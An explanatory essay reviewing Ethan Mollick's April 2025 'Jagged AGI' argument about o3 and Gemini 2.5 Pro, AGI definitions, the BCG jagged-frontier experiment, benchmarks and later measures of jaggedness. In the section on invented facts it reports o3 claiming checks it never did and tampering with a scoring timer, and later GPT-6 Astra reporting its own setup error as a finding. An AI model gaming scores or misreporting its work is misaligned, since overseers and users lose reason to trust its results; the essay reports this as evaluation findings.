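# Ethan Mollick's "Jagged AGI": the April 2025 argument and its reception

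## What the April 2025 post says

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at Wharton who studies how artificial intelligence affects work, entrepreneurship and education. His faculty page, Wharton's *Ethan Mollick*, also lists him as co-director of the school's Generative AI Labs and author of the bestselling book *Co-Intelligence* (2024). On 20 April 2025 he published *On Jagged AGI* in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He argued that two new AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could credibly count as a "Jagged AGI". He meant a general system that beats people at enough tasks to change how they live and work, but is so unreliable at others that people often need a human expert to find out where they can trust it. He left open how soon such a system would change anything.

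### A term without an agreed meaning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be, or which people the AI must match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's criteria were rather different: some self-understanding, autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made.

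Later definitions differ even more. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, a successor to o3, scores 57%. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, but this leaves open whether the system should beat the median person or nearly everyone.

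More measurement may not end the argument over the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the disagreement reflects conflicting values, which the term's familiarity hides. OpenAI's definition, for instance, treats economic value as what matters. The paper also identifies eight meanings that researchers give to "generality" alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on tasks it never saw in training. The dispute was still going in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

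### The two models

Both of Mollick's examples were new. Google had announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, four days before the post. Both are reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem in text before they answer. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, used the phrase "thinking model" for the same thing. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). The model writes out its working, and training strengthens the habits that lead to good results.

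o3 was also an agent: a model that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as search and code. In the launch announcement OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can look up utility data, write a program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain what drives the result, and it can change course if a search turns up something unexpected. Mollick rated Gemini 2.5 Pro about as "smart" as o3 but thought it lacked the same full agentic ability, and most of his demonstrations use o3. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model from ChatGPT.

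### The experiment that named the jagged frontier

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment that Mollick and eight co-authors designed with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They released a working paper that September, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026.

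The 758 participants, about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants, each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

About half the consultants (385) did 18 tasks on inventing a shoe for a neglected market and bringing it to sale, which included thinking up ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to staff. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other 373 got a business case designed to make GPT-4 fail. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

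| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality, graded 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of the argument, graded 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders scored about 32% higher. The 2023 working paper reported a quality gain of more than 40%, and Wharton's page still lists that figure. On the brand case, the AI groups were on average 19 percentage points less accurate. The published abstract reports this as "19% less likely", which understates the relative drop.

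Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that consultants chose the wrong brand because they trusted GPT-4's analysis, which handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews. The prompting guide seems, if anything, to have made the results worse, though the gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level. The last row of the table shows that graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the consultants had picked the wrong brand, so a manager reading the reports would have had little sign of the error.

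Dell'Acqua and colleagues named this pattern the jagged frontier. It is an uneven boundary between the tasks an AI does well and the tasks it does badly, and it does not match how hard people find those tasks. The experiment is good evidence that such a boundary exists and that skilled people can fail to notice it, but much weaker evidence about the boundary's shape. The researchers tested only one task beyond the boundary, which they had designed to be there, and they used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Their preregistered plan also did not include the idea of a frontier.

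The meaning of the phrase also shifted between the experiment and the post. The experiment measured how well people did with access to an AI. By 2025 Mollick was using the phrase for the uneven abilities of the AI itself, now often called its jaggedness. The two are related but different, since a consultant who checked GPT-4's work carefully could have got the brand case right even when the model got it wrong.

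### Cowen's "AGI day"

A claim by the economist Tyler Cowen prompted Mollick's post. On the day OpenAI released o3, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He didn't define AGI, and he dismissed benchmarks. Instead, he advised readers to ask the model a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He added that AGI may be like pornography, in that people know it when they see it.

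In the same short post, he wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will need a long time to learn to use it properly. He also did not expect securities prices to move much.

The next day, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. His examples were questions of the kind he likes to ask: why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, and what Donald Trump's trade policy would do to Knoxville, Tennessee. He conceded that the model makes mistakes and that quite simple questions can trick it, and he said he did not mind if others preferred not to call it AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized Cowen's original claim in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025), calling the argument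 "half-assed".

Cowen had already combined the two main claims of Mollick's post, a very strong one about ability and a modest one about social effect. He had also admitted the weakness on easy questions, which Mollick named and made central to his post.

### From the cheese shop to the surgeon

Mollick first argues that the available tests of intelligence, creativity and empathy were never very good and were designed for humans. He cites his own group's finding that rephrasing the questions can dramatically change an AI's test scores. He also mentions a new paper in which an AI passed the Turing test, where a person has to tell a machine from a human in a text conversation. He says nobody really knows what passing it means. He considers AGI just as badly defined, since no one agrees whether it requires average or expert performance, or how many tasks it must cover.

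Given the state of the tests, Mollick turns to demonstrations. A little over a year earlier, for his book, he had asked GPT-4 for marketing slogans for a new cheese shop. Now he gave o3 a longer version of the task in a single prompt. He asked it to write 20 slogans and choose the best by its own criteria, build a financial and marketing plan with a competitor analysis, design a logo, and mock up a website for a mail-order shop stocking five to ten suitable cheeses. It searched the web, wrote code, and finished everything in under two minutes. Mollick was struck that o3 could work from such vague instructions, because filling them in took some common sense.

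Mollick also showed o3 a photograph and told it to "be a geo-guesser". It zoomed in on parts of the picture, ran searches and did an impressive job of working out the location, which he notes has serious implications for privacy. In another example, he gave it a spreadsheet of historical machine-learning systems with almost no explanation and asked for a statistical report. He got a full analysis with graphs from one prompt, though he gave some feedback to improve the PDF.

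Mollick is one experienced user, and he chose these examples himself. He does not report checking the financial plan for errors or say how often the same prompts fail. The examples do show o3's breadth and how much of a project it could take on without further instruction, which is all he needs them to show at this point. He also tells readers that the prompts he used may fail for them, and that if so, they have just encountered the jagged frontier.

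Mollick's example of a failure is a riddle, a type of trick question that he credits to Colin Fraser and Riley Goodside. A young boy who has been in a car accident arrives at the emergency room. The surgeon sees him and says, "I can operate on this boy!" How is this possible? Nothing needs explaining, since surgeons routinely operate on injured people, but o3 answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

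That is the answer to a much older riddle, in which a father and son are in a crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The riddle stumps people who assume that a surgeon must be a man. Mollick argues that o3 failed, at least at first, to deal with the changed text because the classic version appeared so often in its training data.

Several readers disagreed in the comments on One Useful Thing. They thought o3 had taken "can" for a typo and silently corrected it to "can't", much as it does with any other misspelled request. Two said they had made the same assumption themselves, and one pointed out that o3 found its error on a second attempt. Another thought it would have been best for o3 to ask the user which version they meant.

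This is a fair objection, but it doesn't fully explain the model's answer. With "can't" added to the altered riddle, the surgeon could just as well be the boy's father, because the altered riddle never mentions a father, let alone a dead one. To arrive at the mother, o3 had to bring in the rest of the old story as well. So Mollick's account fits the answer better, even if o3 was also correcting the riddle. The readers do have a point about how much the mistake matters, since many people who know the classic would make it too, and a single riddle is little evidence of any general weakness.

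### "I really don't know"

Mollick thinks a model's failure on the riddle doesn't diminish its success on the cheese shop task, since a model can fail at one and manage the other. He concedes that a calculator is also superhuman at some things and useless at others, but he sees these models as different because they handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them to do.

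On whether the models are AGI, Mollick writes, "Given the definitional problems, I really don't know." But he says they "can be credibly seen as a form of 'Jagged AGI'", which is "superhuman in enough areas to result in real changes" but unreliable enough that people often need expertise to tell where it works. He adds that models will probably improve, and that a good enough Jagged AGI may one day beat humans at every task, including the ones it is relatively bad at. On that view, jaggedness does not guarantee that human experts will always be needed.

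Mollick therefore bases the label more on effects than on any threshold of ability. A commenter asked whether the label was intellectually honest, given that the models plainly did not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. Mollick answered that this definition sets a very high bar compared with others, and that existing AI would have a serious impact over time even if it never improved. Another reader replied that the locomotive also had a real impact over time. This is a good objection, because impact alone cannot make something a general intelligence. The word "general" in Mollick's label has to be justified by the range of tasks the models can do.

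In the last part of the post, Mollick discusses Cowen's other remark, that AGI would not be much of a social event. He agrees at first, arguing that social and organisational structures change far more slowly than technology, and that diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, also takes time. Even with AGI, people would face "years of trying to figure out how to integrate it".

Mollick then qualifies the case for slow change. "Of course, that assumes that AI acts like a normal technology", he writes, a phrase that recalls *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It also assumes, he adds, that the jaggedness will never be completely solved. He doubts the first assumption because agents "might actually accelerate diffusion dramatically". Organisations had to rearrange themselves before earlier technologies could spread, but an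 agent that can break down a goal, use tools and find its own way through human systems might require much less rearranging.

Mollick writes that "we don't know" how AI will develop or spread, and he gives no odds. AI may cross thresholds of ability that change how it enters society, improve only gradually, or hit a wall and stop improving. It might take decades to show up in the economic statistics, or it might spread through the world suddenly.

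The post's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it allows for change that takes decades or happens suddenly. The reasoning is easier to test, because it depends on whether an agent that can work within an organisation's existing systems really spares that organisation the slow process of adapting to it.

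## Was o3 superhuman, and can uneven ability count as general?

Calling o3 a "Jagged AGI" implies both that the model beat people at enough tasks to matter and that its abilities were general. Mollick's examples are weak evidence that it beat people, because nobody attempted the same tasks for comparison. o3 completed the cheese shop project faster than any human could, but a good consultant might have done it better in a week. Other people were testing o3 that spring, though, and one of Mollick's demonstrations, working out where a photograph was taken, is easy to score.

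### Locating photographs

In the online game GeoGuessr, players guess where in the world a Google Street View scene is. In April 2025 Sam Patterson, who ranked just below the game's top division, played o3 over five rounds and narrowly lost. Willison (2025) notes that o3 made the better guess in only two of the five, but those two were close enough to give it the higher total score. It named the right country every time and was twice within a few hundred metres of the location, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 detected that one set pointed to Bangkok while the scenery looked Andean.

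Scott Alexander tried harder pictures in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, mostly old photographs of his own that had never been online. One showed some rocks and a homemade flag on a mountain trail in Nepal, and o3 located it to within a few kilometres. Its guess for a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico was about 110 miles off. But it couldn't place a close-up of a lawn, and it guessed Minnesota for his old house in Michigan. Alexander wasn't sure whether o3 was merely at the top of the human range, partly because Patterson's images seemed too easy to separate good players from very good ones.

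His readers got patchier results, which he collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photographs and concluded that o3 did best at places tourists often photograph. It identified the exact resort in Costa Rica, but it mistook central Illinois for Japan, an error of 10,500 km, and Buffalo, New York, for South Wales. On GeoBench, a benchmark with scores for human professionals, the AI models scored about as well as the professionals, and Google's Gemini did better than o3.

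The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation trials that June using its staff's holiday photographs. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that o4-mini-high, a version of the smaller model OpenAI released alongside o3, performed best. Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, beat most of the language models.

At this task, o3 was roughly as good as a very strong human player on some pictures and wildly wrong on others. Whether that is "superhuman" depends on which human it is compared with. In *Jagged AGI* (mellosouls, 2025), a discussion of Mollick's post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter asked which human was meant, and bet that an expert in any discipline could trick any current model. Mollick's word is fair if he meant that o3 beat most people at a great many things, but the photo tests don't support a stronger claim.

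### Invented facts and wrong sums

In OpenAI's own tests, o3 hallucinated, or made things up, more often than o1, the company's previous reasoning model. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, o3's hallucination rate was 33%, against 16% for o1, though it also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it produces more right answers and more wrong ones. The two rates add up to 92% for o3 and 63% for o1, which suggests that o1 declined to answer much more often. On SimpleQA, a broader set of four thousand short factual questions, the hallucination rates were closer, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1.

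o3 also invented actions. Transluce, a group that studies models' chains of reasoning, found that o3 claimed to have done things it had not done. The long prompt that Alexander used for his photographs, which he got from the journalist Kelsey Piper, has to guard against the same habit. It warns the model, "You tend to imagine you checked satellite imagery", and tells it not to claim to have seen any picture it hasn't examined. For a user, an invented check is arguably worse than an invented fact, because it removes the reason to look again.

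The research nonprofit METR tested an early version of o3 as an agent and estimated that it could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, better than any other public model at the time. o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. On one task, which was to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. Pattern Labs, another outside evaluator, tested o3 on hacking challenges, and it solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of limited help even to a moderately skilled attacker.

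Colin Fraser, one of the two people whose trick riddles Mollick had borrowed, tested o3 on adding fairly large whole numbers, and it got about 87% right. Marcus calls this "not miserable", but points out that many existing systems would score 100%. The weakness matters less when a model writes a line of code to do the sum.

### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

The widest gap between o3 and ordinary people was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The Decoder reports that the designers tested the puzzles on 400 people and kept only the ones that several people could solve. The average participant scored 60% without training, and a panel of ten experts scored 100%.

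ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published two days after Mollick's post, gives o3 a score of 2.9% with its reasoning time set to medium. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 15 of 120 puzzles, too few for the result to count. Later that spring, ARC Prize got a complete run at the high setting and reported a score of 6.5% in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mollick's other candidate, scored 3.8%.

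ARC Prize designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score on them is no more typical of o3 than its work on the cheese shop, a task Mollick picked that showed the model at its best. But the score is better evidence of a weakness than Mollick's riddle, because one silly answer about a surgeon might be a fluke or a charitable misreading. Scoring 3% where the average person gets 60% shows a real gap in the model's abilities.

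The size of the gap varied from test to test. On ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier set, the public o3 scored 53%. A preview version that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 scored 76%, and 88% without limits on computing power. The preview was a different model, and OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable. But they do suggest that more computing power and practice could close at least some of the gaps.

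### Marcus's "pointillistic" models

On 17 April, three days before Mollick's post, Marcus responded to a remark on X in which Mollick had quoted Cowen and used the phrase "jagged AGI". Marcus wrote that "jagged" was exactly what he used to mean by "pointillistic", his word for AI that works some of the time, and much better on some problems than on others. He took the remark as an admission that o3 "was not really AGI", a firmer position than Mollick took in the later post, where he wrote "I really don't know".

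Marcus has argued since 2023 that language models regurgitate their training data with minor changes, so they do well when a prompt is close to many earlier examples and often fail when it differs subtly from them. If he is right, the range of tasks Mollick admired reflects the range of the training data, and "general" is the wrong word for it.

The theory fits several of o3's failures. The surgeon riddle differs from a famous text by a few words. o3 placed Kyrgyz mountains in Colorado, and those mountains appear in far fewer photographs than tourist spots do. Long sums rarely repeat, so a model can't remember the answers.

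The computer scientist Daniel Kang offered a related explanation of the photo results in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted. He thinks OpenAI probably trained o3 on many GeoGuessr-style tasks, because their answers are easy to check, and notes that Stanford students had built a specialised system that beat a professional player in 2022. If o3 was trained this way, its skill may have little to do with general intelligence. Alexander found this plausible but pointed to another benchmark, DeepGuessr, on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as o3, though they had probably not had the same practice.

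Neither explanation covers everything. Sums are among the easiest tasks to check, so if practice on checkable tasks were all that mattered, o3 should have mastered them. Marcus's theory is hard to test without knowing what was in the training data, because any success can be explained by saying that the data included something "close enough."

### Four definitions, one model

Whether o3 was AGI depends on the definition. Cowen's test was whether people know AGI when they see it, and he judged that o3 passed. Others saw o3 as only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor, replying to Cowen and Mollick by name in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* on 1 May 2025, take this disagreement as proof that the test doesn't work. They suspect that people reach different verdicts because they have different kinds of work in mind. For example, o3 did a decent job of comparison shopping, but nobody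 had yet released a useful agent for booking travel.

Marcus complained that Cowen had ignored what "AGI" meant to Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, whom Marcus credits with coining the term. He says it classically meant, roughly, an AI that can do anything cognitive a human can. Voss replied on X to Marcus's prediction that Cowen's claim would age badly, and Marcus counts the reply among the evidence against Cowen.

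o3 fails this test on the ARC puzzles alone. It also does badly on the criterion in Goertzel's book about learning to solve new problems. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model built like o3 cannot pick up a lasting skill from experience. If one user coaches it through an unfamiliar software library, the next user has to give it the same help, until the developer retrains the model.

o3 did not meet OpenAI's definition either. A model that finishes ninety-minute tasks half the time is a long way from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor like the definition's focus on impact, but they think it describes the state of the world rather than an AI system, so no laboratory test could show that a system had met it. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for instance, unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't and won't.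 By their argument, o3 could have been far more capable and still not have qualified.

The most demanding definitions of AGI require competence at every task. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an explainer on IBM's website, describes an AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". A stricter version would require expert performance on all of them. Under definitions like these, a single clear failure is enough to show that a system is not AGI, and o3 had many.

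Of these four definitions, only Cowen's makes o3 an AGI, and other people who apply it might reach a different answer.

### Does unevenness make the term useless?

In *AGI considered harmful*, Milan argues that "AGI" is too poorly specified to be useful because AI is already superhuman at many things and far below human at many others. This is a good argument against definitions that compare an AI with "a human" overall. Such definitions require someone to decide how many successful business plans make up for an arithmetic error, and there is no obvious way to do that.

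But it doesn't work against a definition that requires competence at every task. Such a definition is coherent however uneven the AI is, and o3 didn't meet it. Its drawback is that the answer stays "no" until the last weakness is gone, even if AI has transformed most kinds of work by then. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike. Mollick's label is meant for that period, which is the best reason for having it.

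Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop asking when AGI arrives. They say it isn't crazy to think that o3 is AGI, but that "this says more about AGI than o3". They imagine a much more competent system with the same design, which always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. It would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine. It might well satisfy some definitions of AGI, yet they expect it would still fail badly at many real-world tasks. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences for businesses or governments, mainly because they expect AI to take decades to spread.

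Narayanan and Kapoor overlooked at least one consequence. The blog post *Why there is no AGI* describes a clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft that let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property by declaring AGI. While the clause was in force, a great deal of money could have depended on the definition of AGI. According to the post, the companies replaced the clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032, so the situation is now closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

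### A calculator, a chess engine and a person

Hacker News readers objected to the word "general". "Certainly jagged does not imply general", one wrote, and suggested calling it AJI instead. Another thought Mollick had dismissed the comparison with calculators too easily, and asked whether a bundle of a calculator, a chess engine, an image classifier and a logic program would count as a "jagged superintelligence". Each part is superhuman at something, and using the bundle takes human expertise.

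One reader answered that o3 is a single model that does many things, while the bundle is only a collection of separate programs. Another pointed out that such models also rely on outside tools and are less capable without them, so this answer isn't quite enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary system even plays chess by using the same engine that is in the bundle. A better answer is that a person has to decide which part of the bundle to use and put the problem in the right form, whereas o3 could take a vague request in ordinary language and do much of that itself. This is a real kind of generality, which a calculator lacks, but accepting many kinds of tasks is different from doing them well.

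The most popular defence of the label was that people are jagged too. One commenter in mellosouls's thread said that the critics were setting a standard most humans wouldn't meet. The commenter and their partner work in different fields, and the commenter said o3 could answer almost any question they might ask each other at least as well as they could. Someone replied that both of them can also drive a car, which takes a completely different AI.

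The defence does show that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. A doctor who can't play the piano or practise tax law still has it. But human gaps mostly come from a lack of training, and people can usually predict them. The doctor knows that she can't play the piano. o3 failed on tasks such as a sum or a child's riddle, where its other answers gave no warning that it would, and it answered confidently anyway. The comparison with humans therefore justifies some unevenness, but not failures that are so hard to predict.

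### The 2026 case for human-level intelligence

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a full case in *Nature* for the "people are jagged too" argument. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes for the large language models of the time. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either. It also doesn't require a humanlike way of thinking, and it doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

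Chen and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for general intelligence instead of one decisive test. The lowest level requires a system to hold an adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They place current models at the expert level and argue that requiring the superhuman level would disqualify nearly all humans.

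The olympiad results also count against Marcus's explanation. The organisers write new problems each year, so a system that could only repeat old material with minor changes shouldn't win gold medals.

Chen and colleagues are less convincing on errors. They answer complaints about hallucination by saying that humans also have false memories and biases but still count as intelligent. That's true, but the error rate matters, and so does declining to answer when you don't know. Most people, asked where a stranger was born, will say they don't know. o3 was more likely than its predecessor to make something up. Their levels also depend on a system's best work, so a model could reach the expert level and still have a weakness as large as o3's on the ARC puzzles.

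Duraisamy (2026), in the blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, called the *Nature* article "rather excellent" but still qualified the term AGI. He thinks jagged, expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks has arrived, and that people should judge it by what it does rather than by what it "is". He added that AGI, or at least an operational form of it, "isn't far away". He and Chen and colleagues hardly disagree on the facts. But by using the word "jagged", he and Mollick both warn users that an expert answer to one question doesn't guarantee a sensible answer to the next.

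## How the weak spots have moved since 2025

If o3's failures were temporary, later models should have fewer of them, and their strengths and weaknesses should become more like a person's. If jaggedness is a lasting property, some old gaps will close while others remain or new ones appear. Researchers need a way to measure unevenness to check which has happened, and they did not propose one until January 2026.

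### Putting a number on jaggedness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI as jagged only where its pattern of strengths differs from the usual human one, because people are uneven too. For each task, the Google DeepMind team subtracts the average human score from the AI's score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores. This shows how far the AI is above or below the human average, on the same scale for every task. The team suggests capping the result at three in either direction so that one extreme strength doesn't outweigh everything else.

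The list of results is the AI's jaggedness profile. Their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, which is zero for an AI that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two generations of Google's Gemini:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Maths contest (AIME 2025) | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | −1.02 | +0.47 |
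| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more on the puzzles, where it had been weak. But two tasks are far too few to support a conclusion, and the team offers the numbers only as an illustration. The contest has 15 questions and a perfect paper would score about +2.50, so the maths score had little room to rise further. The human averages also come from different groups. The maths average comes from strong students who qualified for the contest, and a comparison with ordinary adults would make both models look more jagged.

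The choice of tasks matters just as much. A profile could cover mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or whatever people use AI for, and the same model could look smooth on one list and jagged on another. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they say a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

### Gans's bridge

A low index wouldn't show users which answers to trust, a problem the economist Joshua Gans takes up in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer wanders randomly along the line (formally, a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI has the exact answer at randomly placed points with an average density of λ, and scaling up the AI means raising λ.

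For a task between two of those points, the AI's best guess lies on a straight line between the two known answers. The expected squared error is ab/(a + b), where a and b are the task's distances from the two points. This error is zero at either point and largest midway between them, and its average over the gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

The average gap is 1/λ long, but a random task is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The gap around a random task therefore averages 2/λ, and the expected error is 1/(3λ), twice the error calculated from the average gap.

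Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's figure makes it look safe.

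Gans models the decision to adopt an AI by giving a perfect answer a value of 1 and subtracting a penalty that grows with the error. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad should adopt the AI only when q, the error at which it stops being worth using, is at least 1/(3λ). At that threshold, this user's average benefit is zero. By Gans's formula, a user who could see the likely error on each task, and skip those where it was too high, would still get about a third of the value of a perfect AI. In practice, people have to learn where the AI is reliable, which Gans finds is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once.

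Doubling λ halves both the expected error and the length of every gap. The bridge now has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. In this model, scale improves an AI but leaves it just as uneven.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that known points fall at random. A developer who trains an AI on its known weaknesses would even out the gaps, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement. For any fixed tolerance, enough scale also makes nearly every task safe, even if the gaps stay just as uneven. A bridge with spans of 10 and 40 centimetres is as uneven as the original, but nobody would worry about crossing it. For judging real AI systems, the most useful part of the model seems to be its narrower point that failures can become much rarer without becoming any easier to foresee. The difference between benchmark and experience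 also depends on the benchmark, since a test drawn from the tasks people really bring would already include the long gaps.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

The best models no longer reliably fail trick questions like the surgeon riddle. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday-reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on only nine people. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that people outperformed every model, with Claude Fable closest at 81.9%, but has since struck that sentence out.

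A test that Google researchers published on 24 November 2026 is harder to dismiss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants.

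The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across a family. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, from a model that Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each of the five got at least one of four attempts right for every family, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

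Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance on each question would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, and people would lose points under the same rule. The questions are also a biased sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. So the scores don't show how often a model will get a typical simple request wrong.

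Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. o3 also did worst on visual puzzles, but those required working out a hidden rule, whereas counting mugs only requires looking.

### A day's work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October, which had 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked the results against the same requirements they would apply to an employee. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

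Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading that as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read, despite being given plenty of examples of Epoch's house style.

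A second round in November included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's index of benchmark results.

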